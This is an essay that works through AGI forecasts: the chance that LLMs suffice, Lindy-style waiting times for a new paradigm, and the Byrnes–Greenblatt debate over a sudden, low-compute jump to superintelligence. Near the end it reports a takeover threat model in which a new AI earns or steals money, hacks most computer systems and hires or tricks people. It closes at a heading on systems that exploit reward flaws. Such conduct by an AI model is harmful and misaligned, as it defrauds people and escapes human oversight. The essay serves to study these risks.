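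The question behind this figure was about scaling up current approaches, not about extending them, so the figure doesn't settle premise 1, though people often cite it as if it did. A researcher who expects an LLM with lasting memory and continual learning to become AGI could have answered "very unlikely" and still think p is high.

If 76% of people call something unlikely, that doesn't make its probability 24%. If the doubters meant about 15% on average and everyone else meant about 65%, the average estimate would be 27%. Both figures are guesses, used here to illustrate how to convert the survey result into a probability. The converted figure would be a lower bound on p, because the LLM lineage includes additions that the survey question left out.

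Two thirds of the respondents worked in academia and just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Academics have less money at stake in LLMs than company researchers do, which is a reason to trust them, but they see less of the newest systems. The respondents answered by early 2025, before most of the progress on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

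Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write programs for those puzzles in 2024, gave a more usable number in a June 2025 reply to Byrnes. He guessed that if AGI, or AI that fully automates AI research, arrives before 2035, there is a 65% chance that LLMs will have "basically scaled" to it, including through added reward training. He said he hadn't thought very carefully about the figure, but found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

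His 65% assumes that AGI arrives before 2035, so it isn't p. Early arrival is evidence that LLMs were enough, because a route that already exists should be quicker than one nobody has found. If AGI before 2035 is twice as likely when LLMs suffice as when they don't, the odds of 65 to 35 given early arrival halve to about 0.93 to 1 overall, which makes p about 48%.

Byrnes is at the other end, with a p near zero, though he says in *Foom & Doom 1* that he could be wrong. He doesn't defend this belief, but it is probably still a reason to lower p a little, because he has thought about the question for years.

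A starting value near 0.5 seems reasonable for someone without strong views of their own.

#### Changing p when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule shows how far a new result should move p. The forecaster estimates how likely the result was if LLMs suffice, and how likely it was if they don't. Take the saturation of ARC-AGI-3, and suppose it had a 0.6 chance of happening within six months if the LLM lineage suffices and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. Starting from 0.5:

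new p = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 0.67

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, and the two-to-one ratio used here is easy to dispute. If companies trained their models heavily on similar games, the models might have passed the test even if their kind of system will never become AGI. Someone convinced by this might use likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.5, and would move only from 0.50 to 0.55.

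The starting probability matters at least as much. With the same two-to-one ratio, a reader who began at 2%, which is probably generous to Byrnes's position, would end at about 4%. They could see several results like this one and still reasonably expect another paradigm. But they should be able to defend the 2%, because their conclusion depends almost entirely on it.

### Dating the other route

Nobody can extrapolate the progress of a system that doesn't exist. Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten instead forecasts from how long the field has gone without a discovery of the required size. He uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted some time will probably last about as long again.

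The rule follows from one assumption. Let G be the full gap between the last big discovery and the next one, and let f be the fraction of the gap that has already passed. Assume that today is an ordinary moment within the gap, so that f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If a years have passed, then a = f × G. The remaining wait is longer than t years exactly when G is greater than a + t, which means that f is less than a/(a + t). Since f is spread evenly, the probability of this is the same fraction:

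P(wait longer than t) = a ÷ (a + t)

Setting this to one half gives t = a, so the median wait equals the time already passed. Setting it to three quarters gives the 25th percentile, t = a ÷ 3, so there is a one-in-four chance that the discovery comes within a third of the time already passed.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used the same reasoning after he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The formula gave the Wall a 50% chance of falling within eight more years and a 29% chance of lasting more than twenty. The Wall fell in 1989, twenty years after his visit.

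Alexander applies the rule to the discoveries in his family tree. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important discovery is nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, is sixteen years old, so the median wait for a discovery of that size is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within about five. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a discovery as big as deep learning should allow a one-in-four chance of it in the next few years, which is roughly when believers in LLMs expect AGI.

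#### How much depends on the discovery chosen

The rule has only one input, and the forecaster chooses it. Alexander's own list has other entries, which lead to very different answers.

| The discovery needed is as big as | Years since then | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% | 83% |
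| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% | 38% |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% | 14% |

The ten-year chance runs from 14% to 83%, so the rule mostly converts an opinion about the size of the missing discovery into a date. The rule is still useful because a sceptic who says that AGI needs "a new paradigm" has to specify whether this means something like chain of thought or something like the first layered networks, and the table shows what each answer implies.

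The assumption that today is an ordinary moment is also doubtful. People are asking about the next paradigm now because LLMs have been so successful, which may make this an unusual point in the gap, and it isn't obvious which way that biases the estimate. The rule can also be far off in a single case. Someone who used it in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have expected the next discovery around 1985, but on Alexander's dates it came in 2010. Under the rule, a wait that long had a 21% chance, so this doesn't refute the rule, but it does show how wide the forecast is. The forecast has no finite average, because very long waits are too likely.

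People recognise landmark discoveries late. Few people in 2018 would have listed the 2017 transformer paper next to the invention of deep learning, since it was mainly about translation. The discovery that matters may already be in a paper that hardly anyone has read. If so, nine years is an overestimate and the right number is unknown.

Alexander considers whether the next discovery will be harder than the last because the field has used up its easy ideas. He answers that fields also gain researchers, and that the two effects usually cancel out. The history of chips offers some support for this. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, yet density had kept doubling at a fairly steady pace. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, Alexander thinks the waits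 he estimates are, if anything, too long. He may be right, but most of the new researchers work on LLMs, which does little to speed up the search for an alternative.

#### From discovery to AGI

A new paradigm would take time to develop into AGI after it was published, so a forecaster should subtract that time from the forecast period. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first transformer product to become a commercial success. With the transformer as the yardstick, the ten-year chance of 53% falls to 47% if development takes two years and to 36% if it takes five. Alexander's comparison with the LLM camp leaves out development time. If development took five years again, his one-in-four chance would apply to the next eight to ten years instead of the next three to five.

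He expects a much shorter lag because developers spent most of those five years building up computing power, which they now have. A company willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power for a brain-sized model. *Foom & Doom 1* adds that the world now has a large pool of experts in running huge training jobs across many chips, which it lacked in 2018.

These are good reasons to expect less than five years, but not to expect zero. Much of the existing software suits LLMs in particular. A system that learns by acting in the world might need robots or simulators that nobody has built yet. Alexander himself says the leading companies won't risk pursuing alternatives while LLMs still improve with scale, so the chips may exist but not be available for other approaches.

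#### If LLMs hit a wall

Alexander goes further, suggesting that extrapolating LLM trends may work even if LLMs fall short of AGI. In his account, past paradigms arrived when the old approach stopped turning extra computing power into better results, and they let scaling continue. He predicts that if LLMs stall, companies will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress will then resume from the same place at the same rate.

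If he is right, p hardly matters. For example, if each route has a 60% chance of producing AGI by 2036, the forecast is 60% whatever the value of p.

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 fits his story fairly well, since a new method appeared just as larger text predictors were becoming disappointing. But this was a small change that the same companies made to the same models. The 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning fit his story badly. Neural networks fell out of favour for long stretches of that time, and no existing proposal revived them, partly because computers were too slow. A gap of "a few months" seems possible, and a forecaster might give it some weight, but it requires a suitable replacement to be nearly ready when it is needed.

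### What today's trends add to the other route

The waiting-time rule uses no AI trends at all, only a date. Two of today's trends plausibly affect the other route anyway.

#### Enough computing power for a lifetime

In the 2025 discussion of Byrnes's essay, one commenter argued that if LLMs fail, there is no good reason to expect AGI within a decade, because the success of LLMs is the only reason anyone's forecasts are that short. Another replied with an argument that doesn't depend on LLMs. A human brain may perform roughly 3 × 10^23 operations while learning what an adult knows. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected it to cost around $30,000 five years later. Researchers can therefore afford, for the first time, to make many attempts at human-scale learning.

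The falling price is consistent with the general trend. If the cost of computing halves every 2.1 years, computing that costs $200,000 today would cost about $38,000 in five years.

The number of operations is much less certain. A common guess is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, 3 × 10^23 operations would take about ten years, or fourteen if only waking hours count, so "lifetime" here means a childhood. In his 2020 report on the brain's computing power, Joe Carlsmith treated anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second as plausible. Over that range, the 2025 price of a childhood's worth of computation runs from $2,000 to $20 million.

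Even the middle figure is less of a threshold than it seems. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, so large companies have been able to afford such a run for at least six years. Now a small research group can afford one and a rich company can afford thousands, which matters if the missing discovery needs a lot of trial and error.

A child also starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Someone in the same exchange asked why the benchmark should be the computation in one lifetime and not something closer to evolution's total, which Ajeya Cotra put at around 10^41 operations in a 2020 report, more than anyone could buy. The commenter who had made the argument from cheap computing thought evolution was too inefficient to be a good guide, but agreed that both figures deserve some weight. He put the chance of AGI in the next decade at only around 20% if LLM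 progress fizzles, depending on how it fizzles.

Byrnes expects next-paradigm AI to need much less computing power, learning from scratch with a thousandth of what developers used for LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10^22, or roughly $13,000 at the commenter's price. Byrnes also says that one gaming card might do it in many months, which doesn't quite fit, because such a card would need about eight years. Ten data-centre chips, which he considers more realistic, would take about three weeks.

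By his figures, small laboratories passed the threshold some time ago, so further price cuts would do little to bring the date forward. Cheaper computing therefore matters most to forecasters who think the missing paradigm needs about as much computing power as a human brain uses during childhood, or somewhat more.

#### Whether LLMs could find their own replacement

If LLMs become good at AI research, they might discover the next paradigm themselves. The trend in LLM capabilities would then help forecast when general AI will arrive through that paradigm, even though the paradigm isn't based on LLMs.

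As a rough estimate, if AI assistants doubled the speed of the search from now on, ten years of searching would count as twenty, and the ten-year chance under the transformer yardstick would rise from 53% to 69%. A 50% speed-up would raise it to about 63%.

Byrnes expects LLMs to be useful research tools, like search engines and programming libraries, but not to act as researchers themselves. He also says he isn't sure he would care if LLMs did find the new paradigm, because many people already work on the dangers of LLMs and he wants to discuss the world after the new paradigm arrives.

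The second objection has no bearing on timing. LLMs could bring AGI forward by ten years and Byrnes could still be right that the period afterwards deserves more attention. His comparison with older tools does bear on timing, but it weakens the case for a speed-up less than he intends. Those tools made researchers faster, and the waiting-time rule already reflects their contribution, so the question is whether LLMs will contribute more. In an informal poll he mentions, his followers on X judged LLMs a bigger help to programmers than specialised code editors, although a substantial minority disagreed. This is weak evidence that LLMs are not quite in the same class as the older tools.

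Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger doubt, that current designs may be unable either to become AGI or to invent the designs that could. An October 2025 essay, *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, describes a scenario in which AI companies build a huge organisation of LLM agents resembling a research industry, give it vast computing power, and find that it only imitates research. The essay presents this as an expectation but immediately qualifies it, since LLMs do produce useful work.

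This doubt deserves particular weight because the estimate appears in the other-route term, which applies only if LLMs don't suffice. In that case they have stopped improving or lack something important, and what they lack may be exactly what original research requires. A forecaster therefore shouldn't reuse the first term's optimistic projection of LLM research ability in the second. Some speed-up is still likely, because models that never become AGI could run experiments, write code and search old papers for neglected ideas.

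### A dispute about seven years

Byrnes and a sceptic argued about the development lag on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025. The sceptic had put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%, comparing it to the chance of a minor-party candidate winning the next American presidential election. The sceptic used a demanding definition of AGI, a system that matches people in reliability, originality and how few examples it needs. The sceptic argued mainly against LLMs, but added that even if somebody discovered a better paradigm soon, it was "extremely unlikely" to become a working AGI within seven years.

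Byrnes agreed with the sceptic about LLMs but disagreed about the seven years. He argued that in 2018 it would have sounded absurd to predict that an approach described in one or two papers would, by 2025, have received hundreds of billions of dollars, been the subject of 40,000 papers and solved olympiad mathematics problems, yet all of this happened. He suggested starting from roughly even odds that a paradigm takes seven years or less to go from obscurity to AGI.

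The sceptic replied that those seven years had not produced AGI, and offered longer comparisons. About four decades passed between the first version of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and AlexNet. Another 73-year gap separates the first mathematical model of a neuron, in 1943, from AlphaGo. LeCun published his plan for human-level AI in 2022 and said two years later that carrying it out would take at least a decade and probably much longer.

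None of these comparisons is very good evidence, because each depends on what counts as the start and the finish. Byrnes pointed out that the start may already have passed, since many unfashionable research programmes have been running for years. He added that inventors can be too pessimistic about their own work. Wilbur Wright guessed that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later.

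The sceptic eventually described the seven-year claim as an intuition and said the uncertainty was irreducible. That is fair, but hard to reconcile with odds of a thousand to one. Byrnes said he wouldn't have bothered to reply if the post had said "under 20%".

Under the mixture formula, a forecaster who gives LLMs only a 2% chance of sufficing for AGI, and an even chance of reaching it within seven years if they do, must put the total probability at 1% or more before considering any other paradigm. That is ten times the sceptic's total. To stay below 0.1%, a forecaster has to be nearly certain about every term in the formula. The sceptic's example of what LLMs couldn't do was ARC-AGI-2, on which the best systems then scored under 30%. The record passed 90% within nine months.

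Enthusiasts have been overconfident too, as the sceptic noted. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that AI would outperform radiologists within about five years, but hospitals still employ many radiologists.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes forecasts that the next paradigm will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, which from June 2025 means 2030 to 2050. Judging by where researchers are now, he doubts it will take less than five years, but he doesn't rule out more than 25. He stresses that nobody really knows. His range is narrower than the waiting-time rule would suggest. With the transformer as its reference point, the rule gives only a 38% chance that the discovery falls between 5 and 25 years from now, with 36% before that and 26% after. Byrnes uses his knowledge of the research to exclude early dates, which the rule can't do. Readers who are less confident about the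 state of the field should spread their probability more widely.

### One forecast worked through

Take 2036 as the target year. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by then if LLMs suffice. For the other route, she allows a five-year lag. The waiting-time rule then gives 36% if the missing discovery is as big as the transformer and 24% if it is as big as deep learning, so she settles on 30%. With p = 0.5:

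0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%

If she then counts ARC-AGI-3 as two-to-one evidence for LLMs, p rises to 0.67 and the forecast becomes 50%.

A reader who accepts the whole objection sets p at zero and ignores cheap computing, AI assistants and everything else measured on today's systems. He puts the other route at 15%, about what the rule gives for a discovery as big as the multi-layer perceptron, so his forecast is 15%.

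His forecast of 15% is 30 points below her original 45%. Setting p to zero in the formula and changing nothing else would lower her forecast to 30%. The other 15 points come from his lower estimate for the other route. So a reader could be right that LLMs will never become AGI and still be wrong to forecast as low as 15%.

The table below keeps the LLM route at 60% and varies the other two inputs. The entries are rounded.

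| Chance that LLMs suffice (p) | Other route at 15% | Other route at 30% | Other route at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 38% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 45% | 53% |
| 0.67 | 45% | 50% | 55% |

In the middle column, changing p by ten points moves the forecast by only three points, because the two routes are 30 points apart. People argue much more about whether LLMs suffice than about how long a replacement would take, but the second estimate matters more for anyone with a low p.

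The forecast should also change as time passes without AGI. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2036, her original p of 0.5 falls to about 0.36, because a long wait is more likely if LLMs don't suffice. Another participant in the discussion of Byrnes's essay proposed an earlier checkpoint. He expects growth in computing power to slow by 2030 to 2032 and easily available text to run out at about the same time. If LLMs haven't automated AI research by then, he would take that as strong evidence that another paradigm is necessary.

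#### Treating "unknown" as "late"

Leaving the next paradigm out of a forecast because nobody knows what it is amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

Forecasters can easily mistake a vague possibility for a distant one. They can extrapolate LLM trends to a particular year, but they have no such trend for an alternative route to AGI. Writing down a numerical estimate for that route, even a poor one, avoids this mistake. A forecaster can still predict that it will arrive late, but needs a reason, such as the slow progress of neuroscience or a belief that AGI requires several discoveries in a row.

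#### Counting a trend twice

A forecaster can sometimes be right to use one piece of evidence in two places. A rising time horizon can reasonably raise p and also make the forecast date on the LLM route earlier, since she should use everything she knows to estimate each.

A reader who already took the ARC-AGI-3 result into account when choosing p = 0.5 would count it twice by then applying the two-to-one ratio. Treating several tests as separate evidence is also double counting if they all reflect a single improvement. If ARC-AGI-3 and a set of mathematics problems were independent, each with a ratio of two to one, together they would raise p from 0.5 to 0.8. If the same new training method explains both results, p should be much closer to 0.67.

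The waiting-time rule can also lead to double counting. The years since the transformer already include the effects of cheaper chips, better software and a growing number of researchers. Shortening the wait because chips are getting cheaper therefore counts that trend twice, unless it is speeding up or has reached a point where it matters more. There is a stronger case for adjusting for AI research assistants, because they barely existed for most of those nine years.

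Most experts who publish a date for AGI have already allowed for the chance that LLMs will fall short. If a forecaster treats that date as an estimate for the LLM route alone and then averages in a slower alternative, they count the same doubt twice and make AGI look further away than the experts meant.

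## Adjusting expectations of how capable and how sudden it would be

Two people who agree on a 45% chance of AGI by 2036 could still disagree about how it would arrive. One might expect a successor that starts out slightly better than the best LLM of the day and improves steadily, while the other might expect a system to go from almost unknown to smarter than everyone within a year. How sudden the arrival seems will depend on how much more capable the new system is than the best AI already in use, which until then will presumably be an LLM. The trend in LLM ability therefore matters here even if premise 1 is true.

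### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that today's trend lines would be a bad guide to the first systems of a new paradigm. His argument has five steps:

1. A fairly simple method for general intelligence exists, because the human brain uses one, and LLMs lack it.
2. An AI built on this method needs very little computing power, perhaps one consumer graphics card, even to train from scratch.
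3. It doesn't learn by imitating people, so it has to work its way up to human understanding and looks useless until it is nearly complete.
4. Once it does something impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research separate it from superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.
5. A small group could therefore cover that distance in two years at most, and possibly in a single training run, before anybody has put the system to use.

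The third step depends on competition from LLMs. A new system will attract little money or attention until it can do something LLMs can't, and LLMs can do a lot. By then it must already be able to use language and do original intellectual work, so Byrnes thinks it will have overcome every obstacle that could have kept it from superintelligence. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Developers needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but little more to go far beyond it.

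Byrnes contrasts the fourth step with AI 2027, a scenario in which LLM-based systems speed up AI research. He says it needs millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap. Both accounts have the world changing within months, and Byrnes explains the difference with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

speed of improvement = research effort ÷ difficulty of improving further

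In AI 2027, the difficulty is high and rising, but effort rises faster because AIs supply much of it. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low enough for a small team of people to overcome.

#### How solid the low-compute step is

Byrnes argued for the second step in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming graphics card from January 2023 could run a human-level AGI. He estimated that at most about 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and that such a card can do nearly that many operations.

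A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that graphics cards reach that speed only when multiplying large, full blocks of numbers, so they would simulate the brain's sparse signals much less efficiently. Another commenter, under Byrnes's 2025 essay, cited a figure of 5,000 modern chips, which came from an AI model and which the commenter hadn't checked. If thousands of chips were needed, a large company could still do it, but someone working in a basement could not.

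The 75% also covers less than step 2, because it applies to running an AGI, not training one, and assumes that people have already spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient. It is therefore weak evidence about the first version that works. Byrnes expects most of the efficiency work to happen while the method still looks irrelevant, since nobody would sit through a year-long training run that a few months of work could shorten. That is plausible for a researcher with ten chips, but a company with 100,000 could run the slow version.

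### Greenblatt's replies

Greenblatt thinks the argument fails at the fourth step, even for a paradigm very different from LLMs, because new technologies usually work badly before they work well. He expects weak versions of the new method to appear first and researchers to combine them with LLMs, so that progress continues fairly smoothly from the old trends, perhaps at a faster rate.

Greenblatt also expects the first useful version to come from somebody with a lot of computing power. To match top experts, an early system might need 1,000 times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime, although it would already beat them at some tasks. A human lifetime's worth of computation cost $200,000 at 2025 prices, so the training run would cost about $200 million. He thinks somebody will use a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence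 on a gaming card.

A simple core idea doesn't guarantee quick results. Greenblatt estimates that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, yet researchers needed years to get from the idea to today's systems.

#### How inefficient the first version would be

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Byrnes leans towards the view that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. If that is right, the first version of a new paradigm would not be 1,000 times less efficient than the mature one. He estimates that better learning algorithms have improved the efficiency of LLM training less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and one correction to the balance between model size and data.

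As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2. Training it costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, a 600-fold difference. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning to particular hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. He excludes the data factor because brain-like AGI would not depend on training data in the same way. The algorithms and tuning together give a software gain of about 12-fold in seven years.

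This is a reasonable reply to Greenblatt, but it only covers the period after the field had found the transformer. LSTMs worked too, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that LSTMs would need about 1,300 times as much computing power as transformers at the scale of 2023. If the first working version of the next paradigm is more like the LSTM than the transformer, a thousandfold gap is realistic. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power LLMs need to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, closing the gap would take more than six years. Byrnes calls his own reading of LLM history "a big 'if'" and doesn't think such comparisons are strong evidence either way.

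#### Building it piece by piece

One commenter argued that natural selection works by small changes that are each useful, so the brain's method probably consists of many separate improvements. If there were 20, researchers might find a few, build an AGI that is expensive or not very capable, and then need years to find the rest. Another commenter replied that engineers developed the steam engine step by step, but somebody copying a finished engine part by part might have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

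Byrnes answers that weak versions will exist but nobody will find them impressive, because LLMs can already do the same things. I mostly agree when it comes to office work. His argument is less convincing for robots, where LLMs are weak and an early version could stand out. Byrnes allows that some early version might be making money in robotics.

#### Adding imitation

Greenblatt's other main reply is that developers could combine the new method with imitation. A brain has only the few people it meets to imitate, but a company could add 10^26 operations of training on the best human data. The combined system would become useful sooner, at a lower level of ability, and so would give more warning.

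Byrnes doubts that it would help. People don't automatically repeat what they hear, and he thinks a module that made them do so would interfere with their learning. That is a good argument against one crude way of using human data, but Greenblatt claims only that builders would find some way to use it. DeepMind found one in Go, where the original AlphaGo started from records of human games.

Go also provides evidence for Byrnes's view. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to above the best. But Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He also estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, so the same improvement would take roughly 15 to 25 months.

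That is close to the upper end of Byrnes's range of zero to two years. Greenblatt himself expects the whole transition to take six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, so his range overlaps with Byrnes's. Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree more sharply about who would build the system, how much hardware they would use, and whether the rest of the world would see it coming.

### What Greenblatt's probabilities cover

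Greenblatt thinks there is about a 3% chance that a small team, with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. He would go slightly higher out of deference to people who find it more likely. The estimate assumes that no richer group has built powerful AI first and that governments or companies aren't deliberately holding progress back.

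Greenblatt's 3% is not the chance that Byrnes is broadly right, because Byrnes allows up to two years. A system that took eight months would fit Byrnes's account but fall outside the 3%.

Greenblatt estimates a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance of such a jump at any point before extreme superintelligence. Two years of progress is perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute.

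These figures cover every kind of future, including those in which LLMs are enough, so a reader who accepts premise 1 has to adjust them. Suppose there is an even chance that the LLM lineage suffices, which is roughly what Greenblatt's other estimates imply. If every such jump came from a new paradigm in the half of cases where LLMs fall short, the probability of a jump in those cases would be 10% ÷ 0.5 = 20%, and the small-team scenario would rise to 6%. These are upper limits, because some jumps could come from LLM research. On Greenblatt's numbers, then, premise 1 makes a sudden arrival more likely, but not the most likely outcome. Byrnes concludes that it is the most likely outcome only by making further claims about computing power and research effort.

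Greenblatt also counts the money invested in AI as evidence favoring gradual over sudden change by about two to one. The gradual view implied heavy investment in earlier, weaker systems, while the sudden view implied nothing in particular about investment. This evidence would lower someone's probability for the sudden view from 50% to 33%, but someone who started at 95% would still be at 90%.

The evidence counts more against the older version of the sudden view. Its best-known advocate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, did not expect earlier AI to have large economic effects. Byrnes wrote after the LLM boom and treats it as a separate development, so he can accept the investment without changing his mind.

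### How much ability extra computing power buys

Greenblatt's probabilities don't specify how much more capable a jump would make a system. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025), he tries to convert increases in effective compute into gains in ability. He measures ability in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people vary. In a profession of two million people, somebody two standard deviations above the median is about the 50,000th best, and somebody five above would be slightly better than the best.

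For LLMs, he estimates that ten times as much effective compute adds a little over one standard deviation, with "huge error bars". GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on one American school exam, 1.2 higher on the law school admission test and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam. Each of OpenAI's early reasoning models beat the one before by about one standard deviation in programming contests.

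Other comparisons give steeper rates. People whose brains are one standard deviation (12%) larger than average score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 20 successive 12% increases, which at 0.3 each would add 6 standard deviations. Greenblatt lowers this to as little as 3 under other assumptions about how brain size corresponds to training. In his reply to Byrnes, he says he can easily imagine the rate reaching 4 to 6 for AI at about the point of AGI.

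The table applies these rates. The last column shows how long a system would take to go from the level of the median member of a profession of two million people to that of the best, if effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year.

| Basis | Gain from 10 times the effective compute | Gain from 100 times | Median to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs on exams and contests | 1 to 1.2 standard deviations | 2 to 2.4 | 3.5 to 4.3 years |
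| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 1 to 2 years |
| Human brain size | 3 to 6 | 6 to 12 | 9 to 17 months |
| Steeper rate that Greenblatt thinks possible | 4 to 6 | 8 to 12 | 9 to 13 months |

If a system already matches the best person in the field, a hundredfold increase at today's rate would make it as capable as the best person from 400,000 Earths. At the steeper rate, it would be well beyond anything Greenblatt thinks human variation could produce.

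The steep rates are uncertain. The brain figure extrapolates to a tenfold difference in brain size from a correlation among people whose brains differ by a few percent, and some of that correlation may come from health or genes that affect brain size and intelligence separately. AlphaGo Zero's rate comes from a game with exact rules, so it may not carry over to other tasks. But the brain is a closer comparison than GPT-4 for a brain-like AGI, and AlphaGo Zero is a closer comparison than GPT-4 for an agent that learns by trial. Someone who applied the LLM rate to either system would probably underestimate how quickly it passed through the human range.

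Even at the rate in the steepest row, a system would take months to go from median to best if effective compute kept growing at its present pace. Doing it in weeks would also require effective compute to grow faster. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. At that pace, a system improving at the steeper rate would go from median to best in about 7 to 11 weeks.

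### Starting where LLMs stop

Contrary to Byrnes, Alexander predicts on Astral Codex Ten that progress will resume where LLMs stall and continue at the same rate. If he is right, a forecaster could extend the LLM trend through the paradigm change.

The prediction depends on the leading companies switching only when LLMs stall. The claim about the starting point is strongest if the new system contains an LLM, because it would inherit the LLM's abilities. Reasoning models inherited abilities this way in 2024, and Greenblatt expects the same when he talks of mixing methods.

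Even in this favourable case, the claim about the rate is weaker, because the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in 2024.

A system that starts from scratch while LLMs are still improving begins less capable than they are, so it has to improve faster than they do to overtake them. When it passes them, progress at the frontier will speed up. Companies founded by LeCun, Silver and Chollet are already pursuing alternatives without waiting for LLMs to stall, although none has a leading company's computing power.

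A new paradigm could also start above the existing trend line, if Byrnes is right that it will stay obscure until it is nearly complete. Alexander's rule would then fail on both counts. The best AI available would still at least match the LLM trend, because people would keep using LLMs for whatever the new AI did worse. But the new AI itself could fall below the trend in some areas, for example if it could run a laboratory brilliantly but knew very little law.

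### The world it would arrive in

Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear in a world not wildly different from today's. He expects more and better chips, and LLMs that are cheaper, better and so familiar that people complain about them as they do about phones. He doesn't expect a long period of obvious upheaval first, because he thinks LLMs will stay useful tools and the new systems will have no customers.

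The LLM trends are direct evidence about this part of Byrnes's forecast, since they bear on what LLMs will be able to do by the time a new paradigm arrives. If LLMs plateau soon, the world will look roughly as he describes, and the new paradigm will bring a large jump in capability. If they keep improving, they will already do much of people's work, and the jump will be smaller. Greenblatt noticed that one of Byrnes's own comparisons suggests the smaller jump. Byrnes likened LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played fairly well by human standards. On that analogy, LLMs would automate a substantial part of human work before anything replaced them.

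Better LLMs would also raise the level of capability a new paradigm has to reach before anyone notices it, so a smaller jump could come with less warning.

The supply of chips could also make progress more sudden, depending on how many the first version needs. If Byrnes is right that ten data-centre chips are enough, a company could move the finished method to a cluster the size of xAI's Colossus, which has 200,000 chips, and increase its computing power about 20,000-fold at once. Even at the LLM rate, that would add about four standard deviations. The later the method arrived, the larger this reserve of computing power would be. At the present pace, the performance of the leading clusters would grow about 100-fold in five more years, which by Greenblatt's figures would add another 2 standard deviations at the LLM rate or 8 to 12 at the steeper one. If Greenblatt is right that the first version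 will need a huge cluster, there will be no such reserve, because the builders will already be using it.

What a new kind of AI could do depends partly on what earlier AI has left undone. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that weaker, trustworthy AIs could use up the easy opportunities, for example by securing computers that a hostile system might otherwise hack. Byrnes replies that a large enough jump in capability would overwhelm whatever came before, even after five years of widespread human-level AI. That is true by definition, but he and Greenblatt disagree about how large the jump would be.

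Physical work would take longer to automate. One commenter argued that an AI would depend on power stations, factories and long supply chains for at least a year, even if it could invent technology to replace them. Byrnes thinks such an AI could earn or steal money, hack into most computer systems and hire or trick people into doing what it needs. METR estimates that robots still lag far behind software. A system that arrived soon would therefore have plenty of computers to run on, but would need people for most work in the physical world.

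## Deciding which safety findings would still hold

Most of what researchers know about how advanced AI misbehaves, and how to catch it, comes from experiments on LLMs. Someone who accepts premise 1 can't assume that all of these findings will be true of a different kind of system, but has no good reason to discard them all. Whether a finding still holds depends on which feature of the system produces it and whether the replacement would have that feature.

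Researchers can look for the feature that causes a behaviour in two ways. They can check whether very different systems behave alike, which suggests a shared cause. They can also change one factor, such as the training text, and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Systems that exploit flaws in their reward

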